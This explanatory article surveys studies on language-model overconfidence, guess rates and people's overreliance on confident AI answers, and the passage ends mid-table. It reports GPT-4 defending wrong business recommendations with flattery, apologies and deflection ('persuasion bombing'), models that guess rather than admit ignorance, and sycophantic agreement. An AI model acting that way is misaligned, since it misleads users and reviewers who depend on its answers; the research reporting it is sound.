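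Most of the effect came from a small set of components, mainly in the middle and later layers. Cutting about 3,000 of the model's more than 500,000 connections removed 74–79% of its preference for high confidence figures over low ones in these cases. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted the ten most important components, the calibration error on one set of questions fell from 49 points to 11 in one model and from 57 to 2 in the other.

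That is a large improvement in calibration, but it doesn't show that the models became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because a model could also lower its calibration error by giving every answer the same modest confidence level. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so larger models may work differently.

People are overconfident too, but they seem to learn more than language models do from doing a task. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared people with four language models. According to Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, written for Carnegie Mellon University, the participants and models predicted how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and identifying sketches, then did the tasks and estimated how well they had done. Both groups were too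 optimistic at first and had fairly similar success rates overall. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates, while the models tended, if anything, to become more overconfident.

Google's Gemini was an extreme case. It predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it got about 14 right. The researchers collected their data over two years, so the result covers more than one model version, but all the models are now old. If current models still behave this way, the purchasing officer would lose a useful warning by delegating the memo. If he had tried to write it himself, he might have noticed how little he understood and become less sure.

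### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis publishes more recent figures from its AA-Omniscience test, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have said it didn't know. The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", but "guess rate" is clearer. The figures below come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The settings control how much work a model does before it answers.

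| Model | Setting | Published | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high reasoning | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high reasoning | October 2026 | 4% |

A guess rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the calculation leaves out the questions that the model gets right:

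guess rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest, or about 24. The other 16 or so responses are partial answers or admissions of ignorance. About 29% of the model's 84 full answers are then wrong.

A low guess rate can come with fewer right answers. On 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58 right and about 5 wrong, while Argon gets about 48 right and 2 wrong. The published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 imply about 65 right and 17 wrong, or about 7 more right answers and 12 more wrong ones than Carbon. Carbon would be the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer were more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a right one. A wrong answer about whether to cancel the backups could do far more harm than that.

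These results show that developers can build capable models that seldom guess, but guessing rates can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, guessed somewhat more often. An employee who has learned how far to trust one version may have to relearn this for the next.

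In the test, models answer 3,000 short factual questions without tools such as web search, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Many office workers use models that can search, which should reduce guessing about facts that are easy to look up. The guess rate also doesn't measure how sure a wrong answer sounds, and neither this test nor the calibration studies measure whether a reader would believe it.

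A workplace memo can also go wrong in ways that factual questions don't test. If the purchasing officer had asked whether a standby server can restore a deleted table, even a model that often guesses might have correctly said no. But he asked for ways to save money and didn't mention deleted data. A model with a guess rate of 4% could have written the same sentence. It could also have added a warning to ask the database administrator first, but the officer might have cut the warning to shorten the memo.

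## Experiments on whether people believe confident AI answers

In most experiments on whether people believe AI, participants read an answer that they know came from a machine and decide whether to trust it. This puts them in the purchasing officer's position rather than the manager's. The officer knew that a language model had written the sentence about the backups, and he knew too little about databases to check it.

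### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States to judge answers from three models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as physics and history, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

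The researchers also recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer, which participants couldn't see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability of the letter the model chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". This let them compare how well the models' probabilities and the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations.

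| Model | Share of answers that were right | Discrimination, model's probabilities | Discrimination, readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance (0.5). The models' probabilities did much better, so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the text conveyed little of it to readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by overestimating the answers' accuracy.

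Knowing something about the subject didn't clearly help. Among people who judged GPT-3.5's answers, those who thought they themselves would get more than half of a subject's questions right scored 0.60 in that subject, and the others scored 0.58. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Newer models have replaced all three and make fewer mistakes, but readers may not find the remaining mistakes easier to spot. The researchers also chose questions on which the models' probabilities ranged fairly evenly from low to high, so participants saw more doubtful answers than an ordinary user would.

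### Wording and length

The other 179 participants read answers whose wording the researchers had varied. Each answer began with some form of "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came with a long explanation (typically 115 words for GPT-3.5), a short one (34 words) or none, which made nine versions.

Participants trusted an answer more at each step up in expressed confidence, so people do notice hedges. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. But the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data favoured no real difference.

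Both scores are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to whether the answer was right. Some wrong answers began with "I am sure", which misled readers who believed those words. If length has the same effect in an office, the purchasing officer's two pages would convince the manager more than a one-line email, even if the extra text contained no evidence about backups.

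A hedge can be a weaker warning in one language than in another. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions, each with the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. The reply stopped before naming a place, so participants could judge it only by its wording.

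Participants relied on strongly worded replies 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. They also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Models hedge more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do. When Rathi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to express a level of certainty, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were weak. But Japanese readers seem to discount the hedges, so the extra hedging may not keep them from relying too much on the replies.

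The researchers estimated the risk from strongly worded answers by multiplying how often people rely on them by how often they are wrong:

risk = share of strong answers that people rely on × share of strong answers that are wrong

For GPT-4o in English, this is 66.3% × 11.3%, or about 7.5%. In Japanese it is 78.9% × 14.9%, or about 11.7%. The calculation assumes that people rely on a strongly worded answer equally often whether it is right or wrong. That may be too pessimistic for someone who sees the whole answer and can recognise some errors.

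GPT-4o's wording was most assertive in Mandarin, the fifth language in the study, and 18% of its strongly worded answers there were wrong. It hedged so rarely in Mandarin that the researchers left the language out of the experiment with readers.

Zhou and colleagues found that people rely on a model's plain statements, which express neither doubt nor certainty, about as often as on its confident ones. A company that banned phrases like "with no added risk" from its memos therefore might not make readers any more careful.

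### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If people respond to hedges, a developer could make the model hedge when it assigns a low probability to its answer. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with the ratings they had already collected. They set two cut-offs for the model's probability. For answers below the lower cut-off, they kept only the ratings from people who had seen the "not sure" version. For answers between the two, they kept only the ratings of the "somewhat sure" version, and for answers above the higher one, only the ratings of the "sure" version.

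In the remaining ratings, readers were better calibrated than people who had read the default explanations, and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for the second improvement was strong for two models and moderate for PaLM2. Readers improved by following the wording, which now partly reflected the model's probabilities, rather than by judging the content better. The method is therefore limited by the accuracy of those probabilities, which later training often reduces.

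Better-matched wording didn't help participants answer the questions correctly. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and chose the same option 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. The model was less accurate on those questions than on average, so participants had some sense of when to doubt it, but they could doubt an answer without knowing which of the other three options was right.

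This limitation matters less in an office because a manager, unlike the participants, has someone to ask. A manager who read "I am not sure that the backups are redundant" could ask the database administrator and wouldn't need to already know the truth about standby servers.

### Explanations

Language models usually give reasons for their answers. To study the effect of these reasons, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants never learned which.

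| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made participants more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65% of participants wrote a question they would have liked to ask, compared with 28% when the wrong answer came with an explanation. The manager's situation is similar, because a memo that seems to answer every question gives the reader little reason to call the administrator.

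People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong because the researchers chose questions that most people had answered incorrectly in a pilot study. The wrong answer was therefore usually the more plausible one. This makes the experiment a hard test, and the percentages would probably be lower for ordinary questions.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Agreement was 69.7% for the contradictory explanations and 83.3% for the consistent ones. The contradictions seem to have made some readers doubt the answer, but most still accepted it. The researchers didn't introduce the contradictions deliberately,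 so those three questions might have differed from the others in other ways.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation. Participants had finished high school and judged answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

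One group saw only the answers, and a second also saw an argument that each answer was right. A third saw the model's *reasoning trace*, the text some models generate while working through a problem, and a fourth saw a summary of that trace. A fifth saw arguments for and against each answer.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
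|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help. Their figures only partly support this. The reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, so it seems to have been somewhat informative. The answer alone did worst on the researchers' measure of false trust (the last column), which they attribute to participants' limited knowledge.

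The groups were also small. Each had 25 people and made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven judgements. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. Showing both sides is still a reasonable idea. With almost no effort, the purchasing officer could ask for the best case against cancelling the backups, which might well include the risk of deleted tables.

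As with the contradictions about Brazil, an unconvincing explanation can be a useful warning. When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. People would lose this warning if a model got better at writing explanations but not at physics.

### An experiment where explanations made no clear difference

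Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) found no reliable effect of explanations on how much people relied on AI. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict on whether it was true and a percentage for how certain the system was. One group also read the reasons for the verdict, another read the reasons for the system's uncertainty, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

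Participants used wrong verdicts 39% of the time when given reasons for the verdict, 32% when given reasons for the uncertainty, and 36% when given neither. Across right and wrong verdicts together, the differences between the groups were small enough to be chance. Stated certainty mattered more, as participants used 63% of the verdicts with a stated certainty above 50% and 47% of those below it.

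This result may not contradict the one from Kim and colleagues. In that earlier experiment, an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by less than five points when there were no sources. This study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, but it could easily have missed one that small.

Participants in the fact-checking study could also open two documents of evidence beside each verdict. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Reading the evidence may have made up for the missing explanation. The figures also suggest that people who read an explanation do less checking of their own, a drawback that the reliance rates don't capture.

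Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints this experiment as a chapter, so the two works together provide only one null result.

### Sources that people don't open

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to wrong answers that had no explanation cut agreement from 78.2% to 68.2%. Sources also slightly raised agreement with right answers. When wrong answers already had an explanation, adding sources reduced agreement by only about six points.

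Most participants (189 of the 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. This gap may overstate the benefit of clicking, since careful people are probably more likely to click. Even those who clicked usually gave the wrong answer in these cases, although the sources were generally accurate. Clicking was also associated with spending about twice as long on a question.

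Links can change how people feel about an answer even if they don't open them. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants rated their confidence in their own answer at 5.4 out of 7 if they saw sources and 4.9 if they didn't. Several said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

People check more when it takes less effort. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the two documents for each claim opened inside the same window, and 64% of participants opened both every time. Only three people never opened any. The researchers contrast this with earlier studies in which 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside pages. Participants still relied on 36% of the wrong verdicts, and because every group had access to the documents, the experiment can't measure how much the evidence reduced that reliance.

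This suggests that the backup memo should have quoted its evidence next to the claim. The manager would probably have read a sentence from the database's manual about how a standby server handles deletions. A link to the manual at the bottom of the second page might only have made the memo look better researched.

Asking the model again seems to be a poor substitute for evidence. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered three questions each using ChatGPT, then tried again with follow-up requests such as "explain why your answer may be wrong". They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, with no sign that these changes were related to accuracy.

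### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

People who use the same AI tool every day might learn how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and stated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes per question, and answered those five again.

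In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer, true or false. In all of the first four conversations, a helpful adviser argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The researchers told some participants the correct answer after each conversation and gave others no feedback.

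The third experiment, with 420 students, was the hardest test for the adviser because on the fifth question it had to talk each participant out of the correct answer they had given with the most confidence (95% on average). The researchers also tested a version in which the adviser stated which answer was correct without giving reasons. The table shows the share of participants who switched to the wrong answer.

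| | After four pieces of good advice | After four pieces of bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

When participants received feedback, the adviser's record strongly affected how persuasive it was. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance, so it gives no reason to think that bad advisers are more convincing.

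People were even easier to sway when they started out unsure. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one of those the participant had felt least sure about. Without feedback, 90% switched after good advice and 89% after bad advice. With feedback, 95% switched after good advice, and 61% still switched after they had just seen the adviser get four questions wrong.

All participants in these two experiments had read an instruction to think critically because the adviser might not always be correct. No group went without this warning, so its effect is unknown, but it clearly wasn't enough. AI companies often put a similar notice below the box where users type.

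Participants without feedback could partly tell when the adviser was wrong. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, an adviser who disagreed with them persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet those who had resisted several false claims didn't become more sceptical of the adviser. In the second experiment, participants without feedback rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one, but followed both equally. Sah and colleagues had similarly found that people said they were wary of human advisers' untested confidence but acted on it.

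People's resistance to false claims also depended on how sure they were beforehand. Jones and colleagues combined data from all four experiments and estimated that AI advisers were about 17 percentage points more persuasive when right than when wrong if the participant started out 90% sure, but only about one point more persuasive if the participant started out 50% sure. The database administrator, who is certain that a standby copies deletions, therefore has some protection against a well-written argument to the contrary, while the manager, who has no firm view, would have almost none. Confidence is an imperfect defence, though, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

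### Why feedback is scarce at work

Jones and colleagues suggest several reasons why feedback outside the laboratory is rarely this good. People mostly ask AI about things they don't know, so they can't recognise its mistakes. The consequences of a mistake may take months to appear or have many possible causes, and some questions never get a definite answer.

All of these problems occur in offices. The mistake in the backup memo could stay hidden for years. If a sales forecast fails, the cause could be the forecast, the product or a competitor's price cut. If a manager turns down a good supplier because of an AI-written comparison, nobody learns how that supplier would have performed. The experiment's condition without feedback, in which people learned nothing useful about whom to trust, is therefore often the more realistic one.

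Feedback can also make people more vulnerable to an adviser's occasional mistake. In the third experiment, 67% of participants who had just seen the adviser proved right four times gave up a correct belief, compared with 38% of those who had received the same good advice without confirmation. Models in late 2026 are right about most everyday questions, so an employee who checks their answers will usually find them correct and may reasonably stop checking.

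That experience may not carry over to other subjects. Suppose the purchasing officer has used the same model to total invoices and compare suppliers' prices, and its results have always been right, but he has never checked its answers about databases. The experiments don't show whether people transfer trust from one subject to another, because the adviser's record and the final question always concerned similar subjects.

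People should arrange to get feedback on claims where a mistake would have serious consequences. In the backup example, the test on a practice system would provide that feedback before the company cancelled anything.

### AI advisers compared with human ones

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced some of the AI advisers with people. Of the American adults who took part, 140 took advice from GPT-5 and 123 from another participant. All participants got feedback, and the instructions called both kinds of adviser "an advisor". Participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and with the human's answer 65% of the time. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed with them, the figures were 83% and 50%.

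This experiment doesn't show that people would trust an AI over a colleague who knows the subject. The human advisers had no special knowledge and had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, often one they had rejected themselves. Their messages were also much shorter, typically 56 characters compared with 237 for the AI. Since 94% of the people who talked to the AI recognised it as one, the experiment can't separate the effect of its arguments from the effect of knowing they came from an AI.

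The comparison may apply more to the purchasing officer than to the administrator. On the final question, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when they argued for a true answer and only 33% when they argued for a false one. The AI persuaded people 78% and 63% of the time. Human advisers' difficulty in defending a false answer gave listeners some protection, although the data don't establish that this protection was weaker with the AI. The language model gave the officer a good argument for the false claim that the backups were unnecessary. If he had argued from his own knowledge, he would probably have argued poorly, and the manager might have noticed.

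Trust in the AI was high from the first message, which left little room for it to rise. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to gain trust as the adviser proved reliable, but they found little sign of this. They conclude that people start out trusting AI and lose trust only when they see it fail.

### From quiz answers to an office memo

The error rates in these experiments are artificial. In three of the studies, researchers made half of the AI's answers wrong because they needed enough mistakes to measure how people respond to them. Kim and colleagues found that when answers came with explanations, people accepted 78.2% of the right ones and 82.8% of the wrong ones. At those rates, about 51% of the answers people accept would be wrong if the model is right half the time, but only about 5% would be if it is right 95% of the time. Poor judgement does much less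 damage when there are few errors, although one error about backups could still be very expensive.

The tasks also differ in what participants could do if they were unsure. In the experiment with Theta, they had to choose one of two answers, and someone with no idea might as well agree with the AI, so 80% agreement doesn't mean that 80% believed it. In the fact-checking study, participants could ask for more research instead, and they used only 36% of wrong verdicts. The questions and evidence differed too, but some of the apparent overreliance may come from forcing people to answer. A manager can usually postpone a decision, though a deadline for cutting costs may make that hard.

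People answering a quiz question also know exactly what to check. The backup memo contained twenty factual claims over two pages, and nobody had marked the important one. The purchasing officer had asked how to save money, a question with no single right answer. Steyvers and colleagues note that their findings may not extend to longer, open-ended questions, where readers must first notice that a claim needs checking.

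Nearly all of the participants were students or people who take online surveys for pay. Jones and colleagues found that participants who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no better at resisting false arguments, while those who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat better. But a student who has taken a physics course is not comparable to someone who has run databases for ten years, and professionals may check answers in ways that a quiz doesn't allow.

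Participants had little at stake. Jones and colleagues paid nothing extra for accuracy, and the 25 cents that Palod and colleagues offered is trivial compared with a company's order records. People with more to lose might take more care, but only if they knew they were taking a risk, and according to the memo there was none.

GPT-4.5 also argued for false answers because the researchers told it to. A model that is wrong by mistake might argue less forcefully, or concede when someone questions it. Even when told to persuade, the AI advisers conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer. The manager couldn't have gotten a concession from the memo. The purchasing officer could have questioned the model, but only if he had thought to ask about deleted tables.

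In all of these studies, the advice came directly from a machine or from a stranger. The manager received the memo from a colleague, under that colleague's name, and may not have known that AI was involved. Oppenheimer's experiment with Descartes suggests that the name on a memo could easily matter more than its wording. The manager might trust the memo because the purchasing officer is careful with money, or doubt it because he has never worked with databases.

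## Studies of professionals who check or challenge AI answers

The purchasing officer couldn't have found the mistake about the backups by rereading the memo, because he didn't know how a standby server works. Professionals who use AI in their own field have more knowledge to check its answers against. In studies of consultants and doctors, that knowledge helped, but many still accepted wrong answers they could probably have caught.

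### Consultants who did better without AI

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). About half of them had to recommend which of a fictional company's brands had the most potential for growth. They worked from a financial spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the task so that OpenAI's GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the material.

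Researchers randomly assigned the 373 consultants who did this task to three groups. Graders, some of them BCG consultants, then scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was the right choice.

| | Correct | Average time | Coherence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and a short guide to using it | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

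The first row shows that most BCG consultants could solve the problem without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 had the same training and interview notes but spent less time on the task, so they may have read the notes less closely. The consultants had a reason to do well, since BCG told supervisors who the top performers were. The guide to using GPT-4 didn't help people avoid mistakes, although the difference between the two AI groups is small enough to be due to chance.

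AI made even wrong recommendations more convincing. The graders scored wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 at about 7 out of 10 and correct ones written without it at about 6, after statistical adjustment. A manager who chose between two such recommendations by how well they were argued would often choose the wrong one.

Half of the consultants did a task that the researchers picked because GPT-4 would fail at it, so the results can't show how often AI misleads consultants. The other half worked on developing a new shoe, which suited GPT-4 well, and those with AI worked faster and got much higher marks than those without it. Both kinds of task looked similarly difficult to consultants, so success with GPT-4 on one was a poor guide to whether to trust it with the other.

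### How GPT-4 responded to objections

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues, analyses conversations in which some of the consultants questioned GPT-4's answers. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that 72 consultants tried to validate GPT-4's output and that the researchers had a log of 4,339 prompts.

*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants at 244. The same number used GPT-4 on the brand task, so the 72 are probably those who challenged it. If so, about 70% never challenged it. The prompts probably came from all 244, because 72 people would have had to write about 60 each in roughly half an hour.

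Walsh describes three stages in GPT-4's responses to being questioned. When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 added supporting statistics and other information. If the consultant persisted, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and promises of effort and transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further questions, GPT-4 combined more kinds of appeal, defending its credibility and logic and building rapport.

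In one reply, GPT-4 wrote, "I apologize for the confusion — it seems you did not provide any financial data." The researchers classify this as an appeal to credibility that deflects responsibility. In another, it told a consultant, "You are correct in your assessment", which they classify as an appeal to emotion. A consultant who read only that sentence might think GPT-4 had changed its recommendation, when it hadn't.

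Suppose the purchasing officer had asked whether the nightly backups were redundant. In a conversation that followed this pattern, the first reply might add a table showing how quickly the standby could take over. If he said he still wasn't sure, the next might praise his caution, apologise for being unclear and promise a full review. A third might compare the costs of the backups and the standby, and again recommend cancelling the backups. He would have more material for his memo and might feel that he had checked the advice thoroughly, although no reply had mentioned deleted database tables.

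### Whether the replies persuaded anyone

The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing". The transcripts show what GPT-4 wrote, but they are much weaker evidence of how its replies affected the consultants. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the extra material "could overwhelm" users and convince them to override their own judgement. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some consultants to question GPT-4 in the same conversation and others to check its answer against the interview notes, then comparing their recommendations. The BCG experiment randomised access to GPT-4 but not how people checked it, so the fall in accuracy could have come mostly from consultants who never objected.

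The transcripts also can't show that the objections caused the escalation. Replies might change as any conversation gets longer, even a friendly one. A consultant who asks for justification is asking for more data and reasoning, so a reply that includes them may simply be what the consultant requested. A good human analyst defending a correct answer would also provide them. Even the complaint about missing financial data would be fair if the consultant had forgotten to paste in the spreadsheet.

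Downes (2026) also doubts that the business case has a "correct" answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4 may have been defending a reasonable position. But 84.5% of the consultants without AI gave the answer the researchers counted as correct, so people trained for this kind of problem largely agreed on it.

Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", meaning the practice of having a person review AI output. Her claim goes well beyond the evidence, since people can review an answer without arguing with the model that wrote it. But the study does give a good reason not to count a long argument with a model as a check.

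### Models that give way too easily

Downes also points out that the study used GPT-4 from 2023, which OpenAI has since replaced many times. Research on other models has found nearly the opposite problem, *sycophancy*, in which a model agrees with its user too readily. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, cite a Stanford study of 11 models in which the models endorsed users' actions in personal disputes and similar situations substantially more often than people did. Users often preferred the more agreeable models, so training on users' preferences can make models more sycophantic.

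Users can also lead a model away from a right answer. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, researchers tested six models on 1,273 medical exam cases. Presenting the cases as conversations with simulated patients changed accuracy by at most six percentage points, but accuracy fell markedly when those patients showed cognitive biases.

The same model could have both faults, keeping its conclusion when a user only asks for reasons but dropping it when the user insists on a different one. The purchasing officer might get a longer defence of the memo if he asked "Are you sure?" and an immediate retraction if he wrote "My administrator says this is wrong". He would learn little about standby servers from either reply, because the model might have retracted just as quickly if the administrator had been mistaken.

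A useful test would give a model both valid and invalid objections to its answers and compare how often it changes its answer after each kind. A model that changed its answer 80% of the time in both cases would be as uninformative as one that never did. The consultants' transcripts come from a single business case and don't include this comparison, so they can't show whether the models of late 2026 change their answers too rarely or too often.

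### Doctors who could look for themselves

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues provides some of the clearest evidence on experience, though it didn't use a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

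| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestions were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right in those cases. The gaps between the columns combine the benefit of good suggestions with the harm from bad ones, but bad suggestions can do harm on their own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals whose accuracy fell below its starting level when the AI's recommendation was wrong.

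The radiologists in the mammogram study saw only a rating, so professionals can rely too much on AI even without a persuasive explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested what explanations add. They asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of nearly 14 years' experience, to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, while the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

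The step-by-step format helped most, raising accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining a model's reasoning helps doctors identify and correct its errors, but their other results give this limited support. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with the step-by-step argument and about 31% with the simple answer. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%). When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step argument had no significant advantage.

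When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses and both its first choice and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave that first choice as their own diagnosis 80% of the time. A list of alternatives doesn't necessarily make readers more critical, then. But GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and not always the same ones, so a few misleading scans could explain much of the difference between formats. Some radiologists might also have made the same mistake without GPT-4.

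Still, with the other two formats, radiologists rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses, far more than lay participants did in most quiz experiments. The radiologists had the scan in front of them and knew how to read it. The BCG consultants had the interview notes, but such evidence helps only if people take the time to use it.

### A planned test of eloquence

None of these studies shows whether polished wording by itself makes experts miss errors. The effect is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that none of the medical studies it identified had tested it directly.

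In *Eclipsing Expertise*, Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026) propose such a test. They presented it at AMCIS, an information systems conference, as an emerging research paper. Professionals would receive AI advice containing a deliberate logical error. Some would read a more fluent version and others a less fluent one, with the same analysis in both. If those with the fluent version missed the error more often, the wording would have to be the reason.

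The abstract describes the study's design and "expected contributions" but gives no results. Its suggestion that eloquent text creates an "illusion of reasoning quality" is therefore a hypothesis, and the paper is not evidence that eloquence misleads experts.

### Less accurate and more certain

In 2026, several news reports said that AI makes people much less accurate but more confident. They were based on *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which describes five experiments with 3,132 people who were recruited online and were not professionals. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

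The researchers chose Step 3.5 Flash as the AI because it got these questions wrong almost every time. If its advice had been good, they couldn't have distinguished sensible trust from a loss of caution.

The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer when no money was at stake. In the first four experiments, participants could choose whether to ask the AI.

| Experiment | Participants | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
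|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI answers | 314 | 36% | 6% |
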